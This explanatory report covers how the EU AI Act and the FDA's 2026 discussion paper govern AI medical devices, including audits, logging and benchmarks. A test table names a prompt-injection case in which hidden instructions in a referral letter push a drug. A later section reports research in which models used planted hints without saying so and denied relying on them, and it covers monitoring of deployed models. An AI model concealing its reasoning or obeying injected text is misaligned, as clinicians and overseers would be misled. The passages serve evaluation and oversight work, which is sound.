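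The token swap is much better audit evidence than a saliency map that looks normal, because it tests a specific prediction that could prove false and includes a control. A developer could keep the edited images and the expected scores, and an outside assessor could run the same test on every later version of the network.

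## Medical devices under the EU AI Act

In the EU, an outside assessor will be able to demand a medical neural network's training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, obtain the network itself. These powers come from the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems will apply to most AI-based medical devices from 2 August 2028, in addition to the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. The head-scan software that puts suspected bleeds at the top of a radiologist's list illustrates how the two laws work together.

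### Why the software is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a system high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Second, that law must require an outside assessment of the product before sale.

The MDR is on the list, and it sorts devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body has to examine devices in every class except class I. Because a missed bleed can kill, the head-scan software would probably be class IIb or III, and it would be high-risk under the AI Act either way.

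The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to meet both conditions. The main exceptions are self-certified class I devices. A hospital that builds software for its own patients may also escape the high-risk duties, because under certain conditions the MDR does not require a notified body for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The same network could therefore be high-risk when a company sells it but not when a hospital develops it, although a missed bleed is equally dangerous in both cases.

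In 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to leave out AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health. A scanner maker could benefit if its AI only arranges images on a screen. The change does not help the maker of the head-scan software, because the software is itself the medical device.

### One assessment under two laws

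Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR's procedure, so the manufacturer does not need two separate approvals. The main guidance on combining the laws is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a non-binding set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device authorities, and the AI Board, which brings together member states on the AI Act. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explanation of the guidance, high-risk status does not change a device's class under the MDR. Manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system and technical file, as long as these cover both sets of requirements.

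| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | Evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended in patients | No separate clinical requirement |
| Training data | No specific rules | Data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the maker must look for bias |
| Risk | Risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights as well |
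| Records of use | No general duty to log each use | Automatic logs |
| Users | Instructions and warnings | Information for interpreting outputs, and means of human oversight |
| Assessor's access | Documents, premises and further tests | Datasets and, as a last resort, the model |

The requirement for clinical evidence still comes from the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A manufacturer could meet all of the AI Act's data documentation requirements and still lack evidence that its software works on a hospital's patients.

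The 2026 amendments also extended the audit. Under the original text, still shown on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the device assessment included the AI Act's rules on access to data and models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds an assessment of the quality system that the AI Act requires, followed by regular surveillance. Notified bodies must carry out periodic audits and may run more tests on a device that already has a certificate.

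### Documentation and logs

Article 11 requires the manufacturer to prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. A device covered by both laws needs only one file. Annex IV lists what the AI Act requires in it, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and signed and dated test reports. For the head-scan software, the file would also cover where the training scans came from, how experts labelled the bleeds, and how accuracy varied between groups of patients. The manufacturer must keep the documentation for ten years after the device goes on the market.

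The required documentation does not have to explain individual weights, but an auditor could still use it to find out which scans trained a particular version and why the developers chose its alarm threshold. Smaller companies may give the required information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This will save work, but an assessor may still need to ask for more detail, because a missed bleed is just as serious when the software comes from a small company.

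Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the maker of a medical device has to work out what to record. For the head-scan software, a useful entry would include:

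- the time and a reference to the scan
- the software version and alarm threshold
- the score and the scan's place in the list
- when a radiologist opened the scan.

The log does not have to contain the scan itself, because the hospital's image archive normally keeps it. A head CT with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes up about 157 MB. The log could instead hold a digital fingerprint of the scan, which would let an investigator check that the archived scan is the one the software received. This is much easier than storing camera images in an aircraft's crash-protected recorder.

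Under Article 19, manufacturers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Hospitals have a similar duty. Six months is probably long enough to investigate a missed bleed, which is usually discovered quickly. A lung tumour that software missed might not be found until a scan a year later. A regulator could argue that six months does not suit the purpose of cancer software, but a fixed, longer period would be clearer.

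### Interpreting and overseeing the output

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe any technical features that provide information to help explain the system's output.

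Because of the words "where applicable", it is hard to read the article as requiring a saliency map or another explanation of every result. A maker could argue that an outline around the suspected bleed, with good information about accuracy, gives a radiologist enough to interpret the alert. The radiologist can check the outlined area directly, even without knowing why the network marked it. A critic could argue that nobody can properly interpret a score without knowing what caused it. But the Act, like the FDA's guidance on decision support, sets no test of an explanation's faithfulness.

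Article 14 concerns human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it.

A radiologist can easily dismiss a false alarm from the head-scan software. A missed bleed is harder to catch because the scan stays low on the list, and nobody may look at it for hours. A hospital could set a maximum waiting time for every scan, including those the software didn't flag. The manufacturer's oversight plan should cover this limit, because the ability to override alerts doesn't help when the software misses a bleed.

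Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. An assessor could ask the manufacturer to test how clinicians respond to deliberately wrong outputs. The Act does not specifically require such a test, but its results would be better evidence of oversight than a warning in the instructions.

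Devices like IDx-DR reach a result without a clinician viewing the photographs. Article 14 does not clearly prohibit such autonomous diagnosis, because the human oversight it requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. A clinic might have a specialist review a random sample of negative results each week, which could reveal a decline in accuracy but would come too late for some of the patients in the sample.

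### When the assessor can obtain the data and the model

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the notified body's powers, which Article 43(3) applies to medical devices. Suppose the assessor suspects that the head-scan software is detecting the scanner instead of the bleed. The training data contain 1,000 scans from an emergency department, 300 of which show a bleed, and 1,000 from an outpatient clinic, 20 of which do. Software that ranked every emergency scan above every outpatient scan, using only the scanner's identity, would have an AUROC of 0.76 on these data.

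The assessor could investigate in four steps:

1. **Examine the datasets.** The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its work, if appropriate through a remote connection. It could compare the bleed rates for the two scanners.
2. **Ask for more evidence.** It can require the manufacturer to report results for each scanner separately, or to run new tests on scans from other hospitals.
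3. **Run its own tests.** If the manufacturer's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It could edit scanner markings out of the images and see whether the scores change.
4. **Obtain the model.** If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the notified body can make a reasoned request for the trained model and its parameters. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

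If the data do not meet the Act's requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the system before applying for a new assessment, even if it improves the instructions.

The conditions on access to the model protect manufacturers, but they may not hinder auditors much. An assessor who can submit any image and see the score can run the most informative tests for shortcuts. The weights would help with more specialised work, such as checking whether the network's inner layers encode the scanner type or attempting a formal proof. Access to the datasets is likely to matter more often, since nobody could calculate the figure of 0.76 without knowing where the scans came from.

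These powers do not make the evidence public. The notified body has to keep trade secrets confidential, and the AI Act's public database covers systems listed in Annex III, not devices that are high-risk only because of the MDR. A hospital choosing between two products may therefore have to ask each maker for results broken down by scanner, although an assessor has already seen them.

### The patient's right to an explanation

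A patient harmed by a delayed diagnosis might want to know what the software did. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital, as the deployer, must provide the explanation.

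The Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most diagnostic devices are high-risk because of Annex I instead, so the right does not cover them, even when one misses a tumour.

Emergency care may be an exception, because Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that decides which patients in an emergency department see a doctor first would fit. The head-scan software is a borderline case. It affects how soon an emergency patient gets a diagnosis, but it sorts scans for a radiologist, and a nurse may already have assessed the patient's urgency. Under the amended Article 43(3), a product that falls under both annexes goes through the device procedure. This leaves Article 86 unchanged, so such a triage device should still come within the right.

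The hospital could use the log to tell such a patient that the software gave the scan a score of 0.04, below the threshold of 0.30, and placed it fourteenth in the list, and that a radiologist opened it three hours later. This would describe the software's role but not explain why the network gave a low score. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. It is still unclear how much of the network's reasoning, if any, a court would count among the "main elements" of the decision.

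Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

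| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Any system that uses personal data |
| Decisions | Based on the system's output, even if a person makes the final decision | Based solely on automated processing |
| Explanation | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
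| Who answers | The deployer, such as a hospital | The organisation that controls the data processing |

The GDPR right covers more kinds of system, but it often won't apply in medicine because a clinician makes the final decision. If a radiologist reads every head scan, the patient's diagnosis is not fully automated. The patient would have a better case if a clinic acted on a result that no clinician had reviewed, or if its staff always followed the software. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

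The ruling in C-203/22 is also harder to apply to a scan than to a credit check. A lender can tell a customer that an extra €300 of monthly income would have changed the result. For a scan, the nearest equivalent is a counterfactual image. An engineer might remove a bright patch beside the skull and find that the score falls from 0.81 to 0.12. This would help a patient who received a false alarm, provided the edit changed nothing else. A missed bleed is much harder to explain as clearly, because many different edits would raise the score.

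A company cannot override the GDPR right just by claiming a trade secret. The court held that the company must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. A patient's lawyer could use this procedure even though the AI Act gives patients no access to the notified body's file.

### Late standards

Companies usually show that they meet general legal requirements by following harmonised standards. If the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, also unfinished in October 2026, would not create this presumption by itself.

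Logging is much easier to standardise than transparency. A committee can require every log entry to include the software version, for instance, and an assessor can check this in minutes. But whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" depends on the user and the task.

The delay also affects assessments. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warns that they will be more complex without harmonised standards. Two notified bodies might reach different conclusions about the same logs, and a manufacturer would have little way of predicting the result. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission must now ask for standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. These could reduce duplicate work, but they depend on the standards for each law, some of which are late.

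### The new dates

The amending law, in force since late July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It has no rule for an emergency triage device that is both a medical device and an Annex III system, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date, 2 December 2027. The amending law did not postpone Article 86, but the right it grants is unlikely to have much effect until the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply.

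Many devices already on the market will remain exempt from the new duties for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy head-scan software in 2032 that does not meet the AI Act's logging requirements, although the MDR would still apply to it.

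This exemption spares manufacturers from having to reassess every existing product at once, but it gives them a reason to leave a design unchanged even when a change would make it safer. It is uncertain how much retraining would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline may apply to some devices in public hospitals.

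Notified bodies already approved under the MDR can assess AI devices if they have shown the necessary independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amending law, by late January 2028. Team-NB expected designation procedures to start in early 2027 at the earliest, leaving less than two years to designate the assessors and then examine the devices. It predicts bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" if current policies continue. Notified bodies would benefit from a faster and simpler designation process, but the dates support their concern.

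### The complaint of double regulation

Manufacturers wanted medical devices removed from the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission proposed this in December 2025, as part of a wider revision of the device regulations. The proposal would move devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already includes aviation. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission would then have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting detailed device rules. Medical Device Network reported that a large majority in Parliament supported the move on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed in the agreement of 7 May, although industrial machinery did move to Section B.

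In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe argues that the device regulations are already rigorous, and that adding the AI Act's obligations "does not raise the bar" but increases the administrative burden and could delay patients' access to new technology. Delay is a real risk if too few notified bodies are ready in 2028.

Parliament and the Council reply in the amending law that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and that companies can handle these within their existing quality systems. Team-NB adds that there was always going to be a single integrated assessment. In its view, putting the device regulations in Section B would have moved the AI requirements into device law without changing what developers had to do.

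The reply is convincing for logs and training data, on which the MDR has few specific rules. It is weaker for risk management and quality systems, where the two laws overlap heavily. A notified body could also already demand further tests under the MDR. The amendments partly reflect the complaint, since they require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit AI Act duties because a product law gives equal or better protection. Risk management is a plausible candidate for such a limit, but logging is a poor one because the MDR has no equivalent duty.

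The proposal to move medical devices to Section B could still succeed through the revision of the device regulations. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU. The Council agreed its position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's position would mean fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest as well as relevant experience. If the EU adopts the move before August 2028, the AI Act's direct duties may never apply to most medical devices, and the assessor's access to data and models would depend on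 what the Commission writes into the device rules.

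## Generative AI devices and the FDA's idea of testing competence

The medical systems described so far each give one kind of output, such as a score, a referral or an outline on a scan. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, and a single system can summarise a consultation, suggest diagnoses and answer a patient's questions. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on assessing these devices partly the way medicine assesses doctors, with exams followed by trials in realistic conditions.

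### How a language model strains each kind of evidence

A language model is a neural network that writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, after another. At each step it gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T).

The developer sets T, the "temperature". Suppose a tool is drafting a diagnosis for a man with burning chest pain, and the candidates for the next word are "reflux" with a score of 2, "angina" with 1 and "anxiety" with 0. At T = 1, the software picks reflux 67% of the time, angina 24% and anxiety 9%. At T = 0.5, it picks reflux 87% of the time. Two runs on the same history can therefore put different diagnoses first.

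If the software always takes the highest score, it will put reflux first every time, even for a man with angina. The text may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times in this way and got 80 different texts. The server was processing requests in groups of varying size, which changed the order of its additions and so the rounding. After they rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. A manufacturer that controls the servers can remove the variation, but many device makers rent the model from another company.

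**Measured performance** suffers most from this variation. If the tool omits a dangerous diagnosis in 5% of runs on a particular history, testers have a 60% chance of not seeing the omission in ten runs, and need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The range of inputs is also enormous. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in about a billion ways, and each combination can be worded differently. Outputs are open-ended too, so testers cannot simply count right and wrong answers. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of a tool that summarises a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed.

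Process records are incomplete because device makers usually adapt a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that the training datasets are often so large that even the model's developers cannot know everything in them. The supplier may also change the model, which would make the device maker's test results out of date even if the device maker changed nothing.

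**Proof** is of little use here because nobody can write "the draft omits no dangerous diagnosis" as inequalities on tokens. **Logs** are easier to provide. A manufacturer can store the patient's history, the full output, the settings and the model version, though the model's supplier may be the only one who knows whether that version has changed.

### The discussion paper and its two axes

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* came out on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the ideas in it. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, describes the contents in detail. Innolitics sells regulatory services for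 such devices and has lobbied for some of the ideas in the FDA's paper.

The paper classifies each function of a device by how independently the function acts and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. The table applies the four levels of independence to a tool that drafts a diagnosis from a patient's history.

| Level of activity | What the tool would do |
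|---|---|
| Non-directive information | List conditions that fit the history |
| Action-directing information | Advise sending the patient to an emergency department now |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Prepare an order for blood tests, which a doctor must approve |
| Fully autonomous action | Order the tests itself |

The tool's position on the other axis depends on the patient's complaint. Among the FDA's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk. A tool that accepts any complaint covers both, so its maker would have to prepare evidence for the chest pain advice or limit what the tool is for. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make directive advice less directive. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat can drift from general information into directive advice.

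Some versions of the tool might be exempt from the framework as decision support whose basis a clinician can review. A version that gives urgent advice about chest pain probably would not qualify under the FDA's interpretation of the exemption.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a law firm's commentary, compares the axes to the usual risk analysis for devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As a function becomes more independent, people oversee it less, and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. Oversight reduces that risk only to the extent that people catch mistakes. In the experiments with chest X-rays and mammograms, clinicians often followed wrong advice, so a supervised tool may need to be rated higher than its label suggests.

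### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The FDA reasons that nobody tests a doctor on every possible situation, and that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs that way either, so it proposes to sample the device's abilities. Testers would first run benchmarks, which are large sets of reusable test cases that involve no patients. They would test the finished device as doctors or patients will use it, since the foundation model may behave differently on its own. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the table adds a possible test of the diagnosis tool to them.

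| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Chest pain worsens during the conversation, and testers time the advice to seek emergency care |
| Staying within scope | A pasted referral letter contains hidden instructions to recommend a particular drug |
| Calibration and deferral | The history is too thin to support any diagnosis |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient is pregnant, which changes the likely causes |
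| Gathering information | The history leaves out current medicines, so the tool should ask |
| Quantitative analysis | A potassium result is physically impossible |
| Communication | Doctors read the draft and state what they think it recommends |
| Robustness | Testers reword and reorder one history and run it 50 times |
| Subgroup performance | Patients describe the same symptoms in different dialects |
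| Agentic competence | A search of the laboratory records fails midway, and the tool should report it |

The tests would count errors in both directions. A tool that sent everyone to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but the FDA would treat the needless visits as harm. Refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure.

Manufacturers would fix their methods and pass marks in advance, and the people who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. A language model used as a grader would have to be independent in the same way. As Innolitics argues, such a grader could mark far more answers than doctors could. But two models trained on much the same text may share mistakes, just as separately written versions of a flight program can, so a human panel should mark a random sample of the same answers.

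Benchmarks cannot show how a device performs in a busy clinic. The paper therefore adds clinical confirmation, with five methods in order of increasing rigour:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The tool drafts diagnoses from old patient records.
2. **Shadow deployment.** It runs on current patients, but their doctors do not see the drafts.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors describe symptoms to the tool or to a doctor using it.
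4. **Clinician adjudication.** Doctors judge the tool's output on real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** Researchers follow patients while the tool is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Testing on old records would probably make the diagnosis tool look better than it is. A doctor who suspected a blood clot will have asked about a swollen leg and written down the answer, so part of the diagnostic work is already in the history. Shadow deployment has a similar weakness if the tool reads the doctor's notes, and it cannot measure how doctors react to the drafts. Only the last three methods can test that, and only if participating doctors use the tool. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case.

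It is also unclear what score a device should need to pass. When a question has no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel or with "a median clinician in practice". Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should derive its pass marks from the design of a device whose outputs vary, and argues that this explanation should come before any discussion of test methods. Digital Health Insights notes the same gap and adds that human clinicians work without a strict limit on errors.

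### Monitoring and master files

According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. Manufacturers could periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

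Innolitics strongly favours replacing some premarket evidence with monitoring after release, because a premarket study tests one version at one moment and may cost more than a small company can afford. But monitoring by sampling finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the diagnosis tool writes 10,000 drafts a month and misses an emergency in one draft out of 1,000. If clinicians review a random 1% of the drafts, they have about a 10% chance each month of seeing any of the ten misses. On average, the tool would miss about 100 emergencies before a reviewer found the first. Monitoring can therefore reasonably replace some premarket evidence on frequent or mild errors, but it is a poor substitute for evidence on rare, severe errors unless the manufacturer also traces patients who later go to hospital.

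Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices in its guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The current quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative device can drift without a design change. Change control plans would help with planned updates, but not with changes the supplier makes without notice.

The FDA suggests a voluntary "foundation model device master file", in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive likened this to the files that makers of gel capsules keep with the FDA, which let a drug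 company use the capsule without learning the recipe. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself.

The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medicine may be a small part of a large AI company's business. The arrangement would also leave the device maker responsible for a component that only the FDA and the supplier can examine. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would protect the device maker more directly.

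### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

After the paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. However, Innolitics describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 as containing a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision.

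The two accounts may differ because they define generative AI devices differently. In 2024 the FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. If the protocol determines the medical decisions, the FDA may not count the device as generative. Neither account gives evidence of an authorised device in which a language model freely composes a diagnosis.

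Several companies are at earlier stages. The FDA has granted "breakthrough" status, which is not an authorisation, to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

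### Who should answer for errors

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because they say the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on AI devices, hospitals also wanted the makers to be responsible for monitoring, while an association of device manufacturers argued that models that do not change by themselves may need no monitoring after release.

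The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight. In a separate document on federal AI policy, the AMA supports limiting physicians' liability for AI errors. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that AMA members have also adopted a policy that AI tools must have "transparent, auditable data" on safety and efficacy.

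The providers' argument is strong for faults in the model, which a clinic cannot find with a few dozen patients, but weaker for faults that arise locally. A hospital may connect the diagnosis tool to incomplete records or give doctors two minutes to check each draft, and the manufacturer may not know. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, while institutions should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

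Business groups focus more on the scope of the requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as a guide to risk and evidence, but argues that they cannot replace the legal device classes. The Chamber wants clear criteria for placing a device on each axis, because otherwise a small difference in wording could bring a much heavier regulatory burden. It also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier simply because patients use them. The FDA does so because patients often cannot check an output, which is a fair concern about the diagnosis tool if no doctor reads the draft.

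Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, an organisation that represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Under the present rules, a general chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed may give someone who describes chest pain much the same draft as the diagnosis tool would.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The FDA regulates products, while American states license doctors. In 2024, some members of an FDA advisory committee had already asked whether the agency should be involved, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine (RAPS). Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing processes, but that the monitoring might need new powers. *Stakeholders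 disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the industry group AdvaMed had argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, whereas the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market.

### Written reasoning as audit evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The diagnosis tool might write "pain after meals, relieved by antacids, so reflux is more likely than angina". An auditor can read this text without special tools. But the text is more output from the same network, and it may not reflect what determined the answer, which saliency maps also failed to show.

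Researchers test its faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They select the cases in which the answer changed to C.
4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If 40 of 100 answers change to C and the reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. Some of the 40 might have changed anyway because answers vary between runs, so researchers also measure how often answers change without a hint and correct for it.

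In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning revealed the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted a hint the model had used tended to be longer than reasoning that revealed it, so detail in a rationale is not a sign that it is honest. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden asked models directly about unusual content in the question. They often denied relying on hints that the experiments showed they had used.

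Tests using medical questions have found similar problems. Katie Matton and colleagues, in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), changed individual facts in medical exam questions, measured how much each change affected the models' answers, and compared the results with the facts the models cited in their explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which facts had affected the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used commercial models on medical questions. The models readily followed planted hints without acknowledging them, and their stated reasoning steps often had no effect on the answer.

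In a clinic, the hint could be a nurse's note that reads "probably anxiety". The tool may reasonably use the note, but if its draft lists only the patient's symptoms, the doctor will mistake it for an independent opinion when it partly repeats the nurse's. A manufacturer could add such notes to several hundred test histories and report how often the drafts mention them.

A model can adopt the answer in a simple hint without any work, so its reasoning need not mention the hint. In 2025, however, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and its reasoning then almost always revealed that it had used them. The same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute it, and found the second kind much harder to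 disguise.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, like the methods EASA lists for engineers. The disclosure rates from 2025 do not apply to newer models, so a manufacturer would have to measure the rate for its own device and repeat the test after each update. The test would require the full reasoning, but some suppliers release only a summary.

### What interpretability tools offer

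Interpretability researchers try to check a model's reasoning by examining its internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features, learned patterns like those a sparse autoencoder finds, influenced one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances". Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although neither the prompt nor the answer named the condition. When they suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

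Like the token swap with X-ray networks, this tests a cause by changing it. But the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation took expert work.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) describes a change in the priorities of Anthropic's team. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

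For a medical device, a monitor of this kind might flag a draft that recommends reflux treatment while the model's internal activity indicates a heart attack. The translation of that activity into words would also need testing, because it could be fluent and wrong. The device maker would need the supplier's help, since it usually cannot inspect the internal activity of a model it rents. The supplier could report in a master file which monitors it runs and how often they miss planted faults. The FDA could then check those claims without needing an explanation of the whole model.

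### What an exam shows of a doctor and of a model

Some doctors welcome the comparison with licensing. SCAI, the American society for interventional cardiology, has argued that AI should meet the same standard as licensed professionals, who must prove their competence through exams, supervised training and continuing certification (Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiology groups to Trump administration*). The Chamber of Commerce objects to claims of "generalized competency" and wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. Most of the ten elements could be tested that way, so the two positions may differ little in practice. SCAI and the Chamber disagree mainly about whether good results on the tested tasks justify trusting a device with untested ones.

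An exam of a few hundred questions supports that inference for a doctor because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who can choose the right drug for a complicated patient can almost certainly also notice that the patient is a child. Candidates have spent years treating patients under supervision, and they cannot have memorised most of the medical text ever published.

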